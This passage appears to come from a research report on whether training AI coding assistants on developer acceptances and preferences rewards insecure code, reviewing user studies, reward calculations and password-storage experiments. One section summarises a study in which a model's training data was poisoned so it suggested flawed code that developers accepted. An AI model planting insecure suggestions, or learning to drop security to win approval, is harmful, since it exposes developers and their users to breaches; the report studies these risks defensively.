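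*Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways in which preference training picks up such features. The preferred outputs may be shorter on average, or shortness may be correlated with something people value, such as correctness. Either way, the pattern is in the data, so collecting more data of the same kind does not remove it.

Length could help or harm security. The Copilot experiment by Mozannar and colleagues found signs that programmers prefer fragments of code. But *How far are AI-powered programming assistants from meeting developers' needs?* (2024) found that participants building a management system accepted longer snippets than they rejected with all three assistants tested. Copilot's suggestions in that study averaged only about two lines, so the result is weak evidence of how developers would choose between a short function and a long one. Chatbots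 are usually biased towards longer responses, and *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that training greatly amplifies a slight bias in the preference data.

Familiarity may also affect feedback. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites evidence that human preference data favours familiar text. If the same holds for code, the effect on security would depend on what developers are used to seeing. Feedback would favour both a well-known framework's password function and an insecure pattern that appears in many old tutorials.

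One remedy is to add ties to the training data. A tie is a pair of equally good outputs that differ only in an incidental feature such as length, each labelled the winner half the time. Moya and colleagues found that carefully chosen ties reduced reliance on such features about as much as a larger random set. For code, a tie could pair two equally secure functions of different lengths. A company should not choose ties by equal acceptance rates, because the plain-text and hashed functions could then count as a tie, and the model would learn to treat them as equally good.

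### What the calculation leaves out

The model has no term for delayed harm. Using a signal recorded after the Tab press can raise d, but a noticed flaw still counts only by how much it changes the developer's behaviour, which may not match the harm it causes.

The model also uses the same probabilities for every developer. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions*, analysed 66,329 interactions at a large technology company and found that a developer's past acceptance rate was among the strongest predictors of the next decision. Averaging over developers who differ can hide opposite effects. Suppose a tenth of developers are security specialists who notice the flaw half the time and then always reject it, while the rest never notice it. Overall, d is still 0.05. The specialists accept the secure version with probability 0.30 and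 the insecure one with probability 0.17, so their feedback strongly favours the secure version. Across all developers, the probabilities are 0.30 and about 0.32, so the combined feedback favours the insecure version. In their account of Composer, Jackson and colleagues say that Cursor is exploring models tailored to particular organisations. If each model were trained on its own organisation's feedback, the same method could make a specialist team's model more secure and another team's less secure.

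Finally, the calculation covers one request at a time, but training on one task can change how the model handles others. A model that learns to leave input checks out of throwaway scripts, where developers find them tedious, might also leave them out of login code, even if developers' reactions to login code favour security. Training could also improve security elsewhere, if developers reward careful error handling in one task and the model becomes more careful in others.

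## Testing whether developers can tell secure code from insecure code

In the calculation above, feedback favours secure code only if developers notice flaws often enough to outweigh the friction that secure code adds. *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution* (Liu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) came close to measuring how often developers notice them. It introduced CodePrefBench, a benchmark of 1,364 pairs of programs. In 207 of the pairs, one program was secure and the other had a vulnerability. Eighteen developers took part, and each pair was shown to three of them, who chose the better program.

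### The CodePrefBench result

The security pairs began as 351 Python vulnerabilities from an earlier benchmark, CyberSecEval. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, repaired them, and the researchers reran security analysers to confirm that each flaw was gone. GPT-4o also wrote a neutral description of each task, because the original descriptions could favour the insecure code. For example, one mentioned a SHA-1 hash, which is outdated, so the version that used SHA-1 seemed to match the request better. The researchers also shuffled the order of the two versions.

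Two-thirds of the developers had computer science degrees, and 95% had programmed for more than two years. They spent about nine minutes on a typical security pair, and none reported low confidence in their security judgements. Even so, they rated 73.9% of the security pairs as equally secure. Their accuracy by majority vote was 59.7%, with each tie counting as half a correct answer.

Those two percentages are enough to work out how many choices were correct. Ties made up 73.9% of the 207 pairs, or about 153, and at half a point each they contribute 76.5 to the score. The full score is 59.7% of 207, or about 123.5, so the other 47 points must come from correct choices. That leaves 7 wrong choices. When the developers saw a difference, they picked the secure version 47 times out of 54, or 87%. With so few decided pairs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 76% to 94%, but guessing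 would almost never give such a one-sided result.

This is a weak signal, not a reversed one. The accuracy figure could not have shown that by itself, because it depends only on the gap between right and wrong choices:

accuracy = 50% + (share right − share wrong) ÷ 2

If there had been no ties, about 124 right choices and 83 wrong ones would have given almost the same accuracy. Developers would then have had firm but often mistaken opinions, and training on those opinions would have rewarded insecure code in two out of five pairs.

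The same breakdown is possible for the pairs that differed in correctness or speed:

| What the developers judged | Right | Tied | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 75.5% | 18.8% | 5.7% |
| Speed | 69.6% | 10.6% | 19.8% |
| Security | 22.7% | 73.9% | 3.4% |

The developers made fewer wrong choices about security than about speed, but they rarely saw a difference in security. In one case, all three preferred the less secure of two functions that look up a running process by its ID. The function they preferred passes a text command to the operating system's shell, while the other runs the lookup program directly. If an attacker hides a second command in the "ID", the shell will run that command too.

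Developers at work usually judge alone, and one person may notice the difference more often than a majority of three does. If each of the three had the same independent chance of noticing it, a majority on 26% of pairs would imply a chance of about 33% per person. If they always agreed, each person's chance would be 26%. Both figures are only a little above the 20% that the noticing rate d had to exceed in the earlier example, and the wrong choices offset some of the correct ones.

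Most of the language models that Liu and colleagues tested had little trouble with the same pairs. Mistral Large 2 scored 99.5%, Llama 3.1 405B 99.0% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 98.1%, and newer models have since overtaken all three. The exceptions included Gemini 1.5 Pro, at 71.3%, and the small Gemma-2-9B, at 52.7%, mainly because they often declined to choose. So most of the developers missed a flaw that could be detected from the code.

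The comparison somewhat overstates the models' ability to tell secure code from insecure code, because the labels came from analysers that look for well-known patterns, which appear many times in the models' training data. On correctness, the developers scored 84.9% and the best model 68.9%. In 2024, at least, developers' judgements were much more useful for teaching a model to write working code than secure code, which is one reason to get security preferences from models instead.

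### Why developers at work may notice less

A developer deciding whether to accept an AI suggestion has seconds rather than the benchmark's nine minutes, sees one version of the code rather than two, and has not been asked about security. Each difference should make developers less likely to notice insecure code, although the benchmark did not measure by how much.

Liu and colleagues trained small models to compare two programs by a stated criterion, such as security, and then removed the criterion. One model's accuracy on the security pairs fell from 95.2% to 82.6%, and another's from 91.8% to 73.9%. This is indirect evidence, since people may respond differently, but it shows that a judge who can recognise the safer code can still choose by some other standard when nobody mentions safety.

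Developers at work judge code on more than security. In the benchmark, they could rate two versions equally secure without having to choose between them. In a product, they would settle many of the 153 ties by choosing the version that caused less friction, so a weak signal in the benchmark could turn into selection against security.

Working developers have some advantages over the developers in the benchmark. They know who will use the code, they may have to answer for a breach, and a colleague or a scanner may check their work. But they press Tab to accept a suggestion before any such check happens, so the acceptance doesn't reflect its result.

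### What developers submit when they have an assistant

CodePrefBench isolates judgement. Most other experiments score finished code, which also reflects what developers write, look up and repair for themselves.

In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2023) gave five security-related tasks to 47 people, two-thirds of whom were undergraduates. The researchers randomly assigned 33 people to work with an assistant based on Codex, a 2022 OpenAI model, and 14 to work without one. Everyone could search the web. The table shows the share of answers with no security mistakes.

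| Task | With the assistant | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt text | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message | 3% | 21% |
| Open files only inside one directory | 12% | 29% |
| Add a row to a database | 36% | 50% |
| Turn a number into text, in C | 21% | 14% |

People with the assistant did worse on four of the five tasks. Some of the differences were statistically significant in direct comparisons, but the group without the assistant was so small that each person accounts for seven percentage points of its results. When the researchers pooled the tasks and controlled for people's backgrounds, the effect just missed the usual 5% threshold for significance (p = 0.056). The experiment is therefore better evidence of problems on particular tasks than of a general effect of a known size.

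It also recorded how flaws got through. One participant received signing code that worked in principle but was insecure and lacked an import statement. An error message revealed the missing import, so the participant added it, wrote tests, saw them pass and submitted the code with the security flaw still in it.

Perry and colleagues compared each final answer with the closest output from the assistant and found that 87% of the secure answers had needed significant edits. A company that records only whether developers accept a suggestion would miss those edits.

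The milder result described earlier comes from *Lost at C* (Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues, 2022), which used a less powerful Codex model. Its 10% limit on the increase in severe bugs is based on a non-inferiority test, a method used in medicine to show that a treatment is no more than a chosen margin worse than the alternative. Assisted code passed the test for functions that compiled (p = 0.04) and narrowly failed it for functions that also passed their functional tests (p = 0.06).

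The limit applies to the rate of bugs, and an assistant that leaves this rate unchanged can still increase the total by helping people produce more code. Students with the assistant averaged 2.21 severe bugs per compiling function, compared with 2.09 for students without it. But they also got more functions to compile, 204 compared with 139, so their code contained 451 severe bugs in total, compared with 290.

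The logs from this experiment include data similar to the acceptance data that a feedback loop would use. One common bug was to store a reference to an item's name instead of copying the name. If the program later releases the name's memory, the reference points to whatever has replaced it, which an attacker may be able to exploit. Among the 24 students whose final code had this bug, the assistant suggested it 230 times and the students accepted it 53 times, or 23%. That is within the usual range for inline suggestions, so the bug does not seem to have done much to discourage students from accepting it. The figure is probably inflated, though, because it covers only students who ended up with the bug. A proper test would compare it with the acceptance rate for similar suggestions without the bug.

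*Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2023) examines a worse case, in which an attacker has tampered with a model's training data so that it suggests insecure code. The researchers poisoned a model this way and recruited 30 professional developers with an average of ten years' experience. Ten used a tool that wrote whole snippets on request, ten used one that completed lines as they typed, and ten had no AI tool. The researchers did not tell the developers that the experiment was about security. The table gives the share of solutions with each flaw.

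| Flaw | Whole snippets | Line completion | No tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed encryption key | 100% | 80% | 44% |
| Weak encryption mode | 80% | 30% | 11% |
| Database query open to injection | 90% | 80% | 90% |
| System command open to injection | 70% | 50% | 20% |

In the snippet group, developers accepted the planted flaw in 33 of 40 opportunities. The line-completion group accepted it in 13 of 40. Many developers in that group pasted code from websites, so the tool never offered its suggestion, and the other 27 cases can't all be counted as flaws they spotted.

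Twelve of the 30 worked mainly in cybersecurity. None of the eight specialists who had a tool used a secure encryption key. Most specialists knew about the kinds of problem involved but concentrated on getting the program to work in the time available. One explained, "I don't have time to ensure the secure coding."

Developers may reject insecure code for reasons other than security. One developer turned down insecure snippets in two tasks mainly because he doubted that the tool's code would work. An acceptance log would show these rejections but not the reason for them. Every tool in the experiment was poisoned, so the experiment also cannot show whether developers would have accepted secure suggestions more or less often.

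The most recent of these comparisons, *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, used Copilot with GPT-4o, which is now an old model. Each of the 44 freelance developers did one task with Copilot and one without. The harder task was to write a desktop program that gets a user's permission to read their Gmail inbox. With Copilot, 20 of 22 developers produced working code, in an average of 23 minutes. Without it, 10 of 22 did, in an average of 62 minutes.

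Copilot hardly changed the code's security. The other task was to open an encrypted connection to a server. Of the 22 developers with Copilot, 18 used an outdated version of the encryption protocol or did not specify a version, as did 19 of the 22 without it. Nobody in either group checked that the server's certificate matched its hostname, so an attacker could have impersonated the server with a certificate for a different site. Copilot made the code far more likely to work, which developers can see, but left most of its hidden flaws in place. If developers accept code mainly for what they can see, training on their feedback would reward a model that makes code work without making it more secure.

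### How trust affects checking

Developers have less reason to spend time checking code they trust. In the experiment by Perry and colleagues, in all five tasks, people with the assistant rated their answers as more secure, on average, than people without it did. Assistant users whose answers were insecure also trusted the assistant more. In the task about opening files, their average trust rating was 4.0, compared with 1.5 among those whose answers were secure.

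This does not prove that trust caused the flaws, because people who know more about security may both trust the assistant less and write better code. The copying figures partly support this explanation. In the encryption task, people with security experience copied 9% of the assistant's outputs, while the others copied 22%. But in the signing task, the two groups copied about equally often (17% and 15%).

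Oh and colleagues found a different pattern in a separate survey of 238 people, most of them students. Those who reported security experience trusted AI tools more than the others did, perhaps because they felt able to catch mistakes. But reported experience was only weakly related to scores on a test with two flawed pieces of code. Of all respondents, 41.2% found the flaw in the first piece, 18.5% found the flaw in the second, and 8.4% found both.

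When the researchers asked why people trusted or distrusted the tools, most answers were about whether the code worked. Only three people mentioned security as a reason for distrust. Trust based on whether code works grows each time a suggestion runs without errors, whether or not the suggestion is secure.

Developers can also be wary of AI code and still not check it. Most of the engineers in *From Preventive to Reactive* rated their trust in AI between 4 and 7 out of 10, and some compared the assistant to a junior colleague whose work they had to review. Fourteen of the 15 then did a programming task with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and only two caught a security problem that the task had not mentioned. One noticed that a function for updating profiles took the user's ID from the request instead of from the login session, so anyone could edit anyone else's profile.

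That study grouped engineers by whether they started work before 2022, in 2022–23, or later. The two who caught problems came from the first two groups, and the researchers found that the grouping did not reliably predict performance. But two out of 14 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 2% to 43%, so the sample is much too small to rule out an effect of experience. The setting may also have mattered. One participant was satisfied with the assistant's output for the study but said he would not have been at work.

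Overconfidence affects every kind of feedback, because a developer who believes a function is secure has no security reason to rewrite it, complain or give it a thumbs-down. After each task in the Copilot study, developers were asked whether they agreed that they had solved it securely. Every solution had flaws, yet they disagreed for only 3 of the 44 solutions written with Copilot and 8 of the 44 written without it, a difference that was not statistically significant.

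### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from the tasks. An assistant makes code less secure only if its suggestions are worse than what the developer would otherwise have written or copied. In the experiment by Oh and colleagues, developers with no tool found good encryption examples on the web, so the poisoned suggestions made encryption code much less secure by comparison. Nine out of ten developers with no tool wrote an insecure database query, so the poisoned tools could hardly make the results worse.

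The same reasoning may explain why assistants looked harmless in C, where people make many mistakes unaided. The one task in which Perry and colleagues found no disadvantage was also in C. *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* describes another experiment in C, in which 25 students and professionals wrote a sign-in function and a transaction function. Copilot improved security only for the more complex problem. Sandoval now thinks it is more useful to ask which tasks, languages and kinds of failure change when people use a model than to ask whether AI is good or bad for security.

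Differences between participants explain less than one might expect. The two early Codex experiments tested students and the later ones tested professionals, who did not do clearly better. In the experiment with poisoned tools, neither security work nor years of experience reliably protected people. The instructions told the 44 freelancers, but not the 30 professionals, that the researchers would score security. Neither group did well, so knowing that security matters is evidently not enough when a developer doesn't know which check is missing.

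The scoring method can also hide or create a difference. In the Copilot study, no solution in either condition was fully secure, so counting only fully secure solutions could not have detected a small improvement. Counting individual mistakes shows slightly fewer with Copilot. In *Lost at C*, the rate of severe bugs suggests that the assistant had almost no effect, while the total number suggests that it added many.

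The Codex results are outdated as evidence about the quality of AI suggestions, and those with GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro are becoming so. The findings about people may last longer. *From Preventive to Reactive* cites research on automation which found that people's bias towards trusting a tool tends to grow as its average performance improves, so they miss more of its occasional failures. If the same is true of coding assistants, a better model would write fewer flaws, but developers would notice a smaller share of them, and their feedback would do less to correct the rest.

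### Running the test on a company's own assistant

None of these user studies randomly gave developers either a secure or an insecure suggestion for the same request and compared how often they accepted each. A company that wants to know what its feedback rewards can run that comparison itself:

1. Collect insecure suggestions from the current model and confirm each flaw. Write a secure version of each that passes the same functional tests. In some pairs, make the two versions equally long, so that the results separate noticing from friction.
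2. Add pairs that do not differ in security. CodePrefBench used only pairs with a clear winner, so it cannot show how often developers see a difference that isn't there.
3. Divide developers at random into three groups. Ask the first group which version is more secure and the second which version they would use. Give the third group an ordinary programming task in which the editor suggests one of the two versions at random.
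4. Allow ties in the first two groups and record each person's vote. Report right, tied and wrong choices separately for each kind of flaw.
5. Afterwards, ask the third group why they accepted or rejected the suggestion, so that doubts about whether the code works do not pass for security awareness.

The third group should work on practice projects, because planting flaws in customers' code would put real people at risk. The group also needs to make thousands of decisions. A company without enough volunteers for that can instead compare flagged and unflagged suggestions in its logs, but the two sets will differ in more ways than security.

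If the first group does well and the second does badly, developers can recognise secure code but do not base their choices on security, and reminding them about it at the right moment might help. If the first group mostly answers "equally secure", as developers did in CodePrefBench, reminders will not help much, and the company needs a source of security information other than its users' reactions.

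## Checking whether developers seek security without being asked

A developer may accept insecure code because they can't see the flaw, or because they never think to look for one. CodePrefBench asked about security directly, so it mostly tested whether developers can see flaws. Password storage is a better test of whether they think to look, because many developers can store passwords properly once someone brings up security.

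### The password-storage experiments

Naiakshina, Herzog and colleagues designed an experiment to distinguish between these two explanations in *Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?* (2017). They gave 20 computer science students up to eight hours to write the registration function for a social network, much like the function in this report's running example. They told half the students to store the passwords securely, and told the other half that the study was about the usability of Java frameworks, without mentioning security.

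All the students who were not told about security stored the passwords in plain text. Lack of knowledge does not explain this, because some students who understood security well did not apply what they knew, while some who knew very little wrote secure code when the researchers asked for it. Half the students had a framework with built-in password hashing, but it did not help those who never thought of using it. Most students who were asked for security still got the function working first and added security afterwards, some of them with outdated methods.

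In *Deception Task Design in Developer Password Studies*, Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues (2018) extended the experiment to 40 students, including most of the original 20. Only 2 of the 20 students without the security instruction attempted a secure solution, compared with 14 of the 20 who had it.

Students may skip security because they know nobody will use their code, so Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues (2019) tested freelance developers in *If you want, I can store the encrypted password*. Significantly fewer freelancers stored passwords securely when the request did not mention security, and doubling the pay from €100 to €200 made no difference. Naiakshina's thesis, *Don't Blame Developers!*, extends the comparison to developers employed by companies, and asking for security had a significant effect on them too. In a further replication with freelancers, it did not matter whether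 the researchers presented the task as real company work or as a study.

*Do this! Do that!, And nothing will happen* (2021) found that freelancers also had a wider range of misconceptions about password storage than students. Many developers in the study who stored passwords insecurely thought they were following best practice, so inattention doesn't fully explain even this well-known flaw.

### The same task with AI assistants

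An assistant could change these results by hashing passwords without being asked, or by reminding the developer to do it. Yardim, Serafini and colleagues (2026), in *The AI tool can't make it any worse*, repeated the experiment to test this. They collected data from 21 students between August and November 2023 and from 80 freelancers between February and June 2024. The participants mostly used ChatGPT. Newer models have long since replaced the ones it used then, but the researchers argue that developers' habits change more slowly than the tools.

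The researchers randomly divided the participants into four groups. One group received no extra instruction, one was asked to use an AI tool of their choice, one was told "Please ensure that the user password is stored securely", and one received both instructions. Everyone was free to use AI.

The researchers scored each solution from 0 to 7. Hashing and salting earned a point each, and the other points depended on details such as the length of the hash and how the program generated the salt. A score of 6 met the industry standard, while a single fast hash without a salt typically earned 2. The table gives the freelancers' results, with 20 people in each group.

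| Extra instruction | Mean first score | Stored a hash at first | Scored 6 or more at first | Mean final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3 | 4 | 4 | 5.2 |
| Use AI | 0.3 | 2 | 0 | 3.4 |
| Store passwords securely | 4.0 | 16 | 10 | 4.6 |
| Both | 3.3 | 14 | 9 | 3.9 |

In their first submission, 30 of the 40 freelancers given the security instruction stored a hash, compared with 6 of the 40 who weren't given it. Each group with the instruction scored significantly higher than each group without it. Asking freelancers to use AI had no significant effect, whether or not they also had the security instruction.

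Developers may not realise how much they depend on being asked for security. Of the 40 freelancers who were told to store passwords securely, 31 said they would have done so anyway. But of the 40 who were not told, 34 did not store a hash at first. The researchers assigned the groups at random, so the second group is a fair guide to what the first would have done without the instruction.

The final scores help to separate inattention from inability. When freelancers submitted code that stored passwords in plain text, the researchers asked them to make the storage secure. Of the 40 freelancers who had not been given the security instruction, 32 received this request. 28 of the 32 then stored a hash, and 16 of those met the industry standard. For those 16, inattention seems to have been the main problem, since they could solve the task properly once they knew security mattered. The other 12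 fell short of the standard, often because they left out the salt or used a fast hash. The remaining four used Base64, a way of rewriting data in different characters that anyone can reverse. Some freelancers who used Base64 called the result "encrypted" and saw no need to change it.

Among freelancers given both instructions, the 13 who used AI had a mean first score of 4.62, compared with 0.86 for the 7 who did not. The difference was statistically significant, but people chose whether to follow the AI instruction. Six of the seven who ignored it also stored passwords in plain text, despite the security instruction, so they may have read the task less carefully or known less about security. In the group given only the security instruction, the gap was much smaller, at 4.18 for people who used AI and 3.72 for those who did not. An assistant may well help a developer who is already trying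 to write secure code, but the experiment can't show by how much.

The students' scores are less informative because only 8 of the 21 managed to store any user data. None of the five students without extra instructions managed it, so the lack of hashing in their code is weak evidence about their attention to security. But the researchers also recorded the students' screens, and the recordings show what the students did with the assistant's advice.

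One student, who had been told to use AI but hadn't been told to consider security, asked ChatGPT about checking passwords. ChatGPT recommended bcrypt, a standard password-hashing function, among several suggestions for making the program work. The student adopted every suggestion except bcrypt and later said they had been unaware of security. Another student, who had been told to consider security, received advice to hash and salt the passwords but still carried on trying to get the program to work.

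If a company trained a model on which parts of its answers users keep, the first of these sessions would have rewarded the model for everything in its answer except the security advice. Two students are too few to show how often this happens, but their sessions illustrate how feedback can select against security even when the assistant gives good advice and the user doesn't object to it.

### Copying from sources that developers distrust

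Fourteen of the 21 students told the interviewer they did not trust AI suggestions about security. Some worried that the model's knowledge was out of date, and others that it might leave out something important. Two of the 14 still copied hashing code from an assistant into their solutions. Only two of the 21 checked every snippet before using it. Stated distrust is therefore a poor predictor of what a developer will accept.

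In *Using AI Assistants in Software Development*, Klemmer, Horstmann and colleagues (2024) found a similar gap among professionals. They interviewed 27 people between July 2023 and March 2024, including software engineers, team leads and security testers, and reviewed 190 Reddit posts and comments. Most of the interviewees mistrusted the security of AI suggestions, yet almost all used assistants to generate code.

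Their mistrust led them to check the code. Almost all said they read it first, many then ran it and fixed what failed, and about half mentioned review by colleagues. But when reading the code, most cared more about whether it worked than whether it was secure, and one did not check security at all. Another generated only a few lines at a time and thought such small functions raised no security concerns. A developer who reasons this way could fail to check a line that matters for security, such as the one that saves a password.

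These interviewees probably paid more attention to security than most developers do, because the researchers recruited people who dealt with security at least sometimes, and eight were security specialists. People may also exaggerate how carefully they check code when a researcher asks. Most developers may therefore check less than the interviews suggest.

Developers were copying code without properly checking it long before they had AI assistants. In a 2016 experiment summarised by Naiakshina and colleagues, Acar and colleagues gave 54 developers four security-related tasks in an Android app. Some could use only the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, some only books and some only the official documentation, while the rest could use any source. Those restricted to Stack Overflow wrote less secure code. According to Klemmer and colleagues, Acar and colleagues also found that only 17%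 of Stack Overflow posts contained secure snippets.

Insecure snippets also reached published software. In 2017, Fischer and colleagues analysed 1.3 million Android apps and found code from Stack Overflow in 15.4% of them. Of the copied code they analysed, 97.9% had at least one insecure part.

The 2018 password study found the opposite. Every student who copied code handed in a secure solution. One likely reason is that storing a password in plain text takes so little code that there is hardly anything to copy. A student who looked for password code had probably already decided to hash the password, and the examples they found were good enough. In the AI version of the experiment, too, every student who added any security did so by copying. One copied code from ChatGPT that used bcrypt with a salt, without knowing what a salt was for.

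Code that developers copy is as good or bad as its source, whether or not they understand the code, as the experiment with poisoned assistants also showed.

This is a problem for a company that trains its model on which code developers accept. Developers copy the model's code when it is secure, but many also copy insecure code that works. Their acceptance therefore largely rewards the model for whatever it already does, including writing security flaws.

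### What feedback measures when the request omits security

A developer who asks for a registration function without mentioning security will usually judge the result by whether users can register and log in. Feedback on such a request therefore mainly measures whether the code works. For plain-text passwords, the noticing rate *d* from the earlier calculation may be low because developers aren't checking how passwords are stored, so even a little friction from secure code can make the feedback favor the insecure version.

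Inline suggestions are especially prone to this problem, because the developer usually types code without making an explicit request. Unless a comment or the surrounding code mentions security, the model has no indication that security matters, and the developer has no reminder.

The model may also leave security out of its first answer. One professional in the interviews complained that the assistant did not hash or salt passwords unless told to, and another that ChatGPT omitted security steps by default. Current models may do better, but a company should test its own model with requests that do not mention security, because asking for "secure" code does not test what the model does by default.

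### What changes when the request mentions security

When a request mentions security, the model is more likely to include a hash and the developer is more likely to notice if one is missing. Both effects depend on how the developer passes the requirement to the model. In the study by Yardim and colleagues, some participants pasted the instruction word for word and others rephrased it, while some gave the assistant only part of the task's context.

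The earlier calculation shows how this could affect training. Suppose developers notice plain-text storage 5% of the time when the request doesn't mention security, as before, and 60% of the time when it does. The 60% is a guess. The values for friction (0.04) and for the effect of noticing the flaw (0.20) are unchanged.

| Request | Secure reward minus insecure reward | Secure share after training, β = 0.1 | Secure share after training, β = 0.02 |
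|---|---|---|---|
| Does not mention security | 0.05 × 0.20 − 0.04 = −0.03 | 43% | 18% |
| Mentions security | 0.60 × 0.20 − 0.04 = +0.08 | 69% | 98% |

In both rows, the model starts out writing the secure version half the time. Feedback from the same developers then teaches it to hash passwords when the request mentions security and to store them in plain text otherwise. A company that tested the model only with prompts that mention security would conclude that training had made it safer.

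This assumes the model learns to treat the two kinds of request separately. If it learned a single habit for both, training would favor the version with the higher average reward. That would be the secure version only if more than about 27% of the requests mentioned security (0.03 ÷ 0.11). A real model would probably fall in between, with some of what it learns from one kind of request carrying over to the other.

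A company can count how many of its requests mention security and compare acceptance rates between those that do and those that don't. But developers who bring up security on their own probably know more about it, so the comparison would mix the effect of mentioning security with the effect of that knowledge. Yardim and colleagues avoided this problem by assigning the instruction at random, and a company could do the same in practice projects. Later experiments used the same password task to test whether a warning shown by the tool is an effective reminder.

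When security is mentioned, developers may still reject secure code that is inconvenient to use. ChatGPT recommended bcrypt to two students who had both instructions, but one had trouble importing the library and the other did not want to depend on an external one. Both asked for a version that needed no library, and ChatGPT gave them SHA-256, a fast hash poorly suited to passwords, in one case without a salt. A system that recorded which code these students kept would have rewarded the weaker versions over bcrypt, even though the students had been asked to store passwords securely and were trying to do so.

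### How far a general instruction reaches

The instructions in the password experiments specified what developers had to protect. Developers who are asked only to "make it secure" have to work out for themselves what could go wrong. *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* tested this kind of general instruction with 159 developers, most of them freelancers or company employees. The researchers asked all of them to pay attention to security while writing registration, login and two other functions for a Python web application. One group worked without AI, one used the free version of Google's Gemini, and one used the paid version.

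The researchers checked each working solution for five kinds of flaw and gave one point for each kind it avoided. The mean scores were 1.81 without AI, 2.07 with free Gemini and 2.26 with paid Gemini, but the differences were not statistically significant. Developers who had programmed for more years scored somewhat higher, but those who reported security experience did not. Since everyone had the instruction, the study can show which flaws remained but not what the instruction achieved.

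| Flaw | No AI | Free Gemini | Paid Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure password storage | 40% | 17% | 20% |
| Database query open to injection | 21% | 7% | 14% |
| Page that can run an attacker's script | 79% | 85% | 66% |
| Poor checking of input | 83% | 90% | 78% |
| Cross-site request forgery | 96% | 93% | 96% |

Password storage improved the most with Gemini, although the assistant did not always raise the subject. One developer reported that its first answers for registration and login would have stored passwords in plain text. That developer knew about password storage and tested the code at each step, but someone who knew less might have accepted the first version that worked.

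Almost every solution was open to cross-site request forgery, in which an attacker's web page makes a logged-in user's browser send a request the user did not intend. Only 4 of the 159 developers said they had taken measures against it, while 47 listed hashing among the security practices they had followed. Developers seem to have applied the general instruction mostly to flaws they already had in mind, and Gemini did little to help them address others.

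Feedback on requests that mention security is therefore more informative about some flaws than others. It may favour hashed passwords but reveal almost nothing about request forgery. Developers can also be confident in insecure code. On average, developers in all three groups rated the security of their solutions above 5 out of 7, although the typical solution avoided only about two of the five flaws. If a company assumed that code was secure because developers had asked for secure code and approved the result, it would mislabel much of this code and then train the model on those labels.

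## Deciding when to warn, ask or block

In the password experiments, a single instruction about secure storage made freelancers much more likely to hash passwords. A coding tool could give a similar reminder whenever it detects a risk. But every reminder takes some of the developer's time and attention, so a company has to decide which risks to raise and how forcefully.

The tool has four options. It can continue without alerting the developer, perhaps keeping a record. It can show a warning, which the developer may read or ignore. It can ask a question and wait for the answer. Or it can block the action until the developer changes the code or deliberately overrides the block.

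### When ignoring a warning is rational

Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, argued that people who ignore security advice are often making a sensible choice. Advice costs everyone a little effort every day, while the attack it guards against harms only a few people a year. Following it pays off only if:

cost of following the advice < reduction in the chance of harm × size of the harm

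Suppose an attack hits 1% of users a year and each victim spends 10 hours clearing up. The average loss is 6 minutes per user per year, or about one second a day. Advice that takes each user longer than that to follow uses more time than it saves, even if it stops every attack.

Much real advice fails this test. Herley estimated that phishing (tricking people into typing their passwords into a fake site) caught 0.37% of users a year. At 10 hours per victim, that is an average loss of 2.2 minutes per user. Checking web addresses for one minute a day would take 365 minutes a year, 164 times as much. Banks also refunded most stolen money, so users had even less to gain from checking. Herley found no evidence that certificate warnings, which browsers show when they can't confirm a site's identity, had ever saved a user from harm. Almost all of them came from legitimate sites with faulty settings.

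In these examples, the people who follow the advice are also the ones it protects. With insecure code, the developer would spend the time securing it, but a breach would harm the application's users. Suppose that hashing passwords takes a developer 10 extra minutes, the site has 10,000 users, and there is a 2% chance that an attacker copies the database. If the passwords were stored in plain text, each user would then have to spend an hour changing passwords on other sites. The expected harm is 0.02 × 10,000 × 1 = 200 hours, which is 1,200 times as long as the hashing takes.

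Skipping the hashing can still save the developer time on average. Suppose a breach would take 20 hours to repair, but this developer has only a one-in-four chance of still being responsible for the site. The developer's expected loss is 0.02 × 0.25 × 20 = 0.1 hours, or 6 minutes, which is less than the 10 minutes that hashing takes. Many developers care about their users and would add hashing anyway, but a company can't assume that all of them will.

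Herley's argument therefore still helps predict what developers will do, but it no longer shows that following the advice isn't worth the effort. As Herley pointed out, advice has to be worth the effort to the user. A company can reduce the developer's effort by supplying the replacement code with the warning, or give the developer more reason to fix the flaw by making someone answer for it in a review.

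A company that relies on the 200-hour figure could also end up warning too much. If only one warning in a thousand were right, reading all thousand at 30 seconds each would take about 8 hours, so the warnings would still seem worthwhile. But that comparison assumes developers read the thousandth warning as carefully as the first.

### How design and repetition changed the response to browser warnings

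Browsers provide the largest body of evidence on how people respond to security warnings. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) analysed 25.4 million warnings that Firefox and Chrome showed to users who had agreed to share data. The table gives the share of warnings that users clicked through to reach the site.

| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
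| Certificate | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Users heeded most warnings of each type, except Chrome's certificate warnings. The malware and phishing warnings were almost always right, whereas certificate warnings often came from harmless mistakes. That fits Herley's account, although the warnings differed in other ways too.

The two browsers' certificate warnings dealt with the same kind of problem, yet their click-through rates differed by 37 percentage points. Firefox's warning showed a picture of a police officer, used the word "untrusted" in the title and required three clicks to continue, while Chrome's required one. The extra clicks probably weren't the main reason for the difference, because Chrome's malware warning took more clicks to bypass than Firefox's and users still bypassed it more often.

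Design doesn't explain the whole gap. Chrome did not let users bypass certificate warnings on some important sites, such as PayPal, so its figure leaves out cases in which people may have been especially careful. Akhawe and Felt calculated that this could account for up to 15 of the 37 points. Firefox also remembered exceptions, so someone who turned back from one faulty site and visited a second one nine times would have a click-through rate of 50% in Firefox and 90% in Chrome. The Firefox certificate figure comes from only about 11,000 warnings in a pre-release version.

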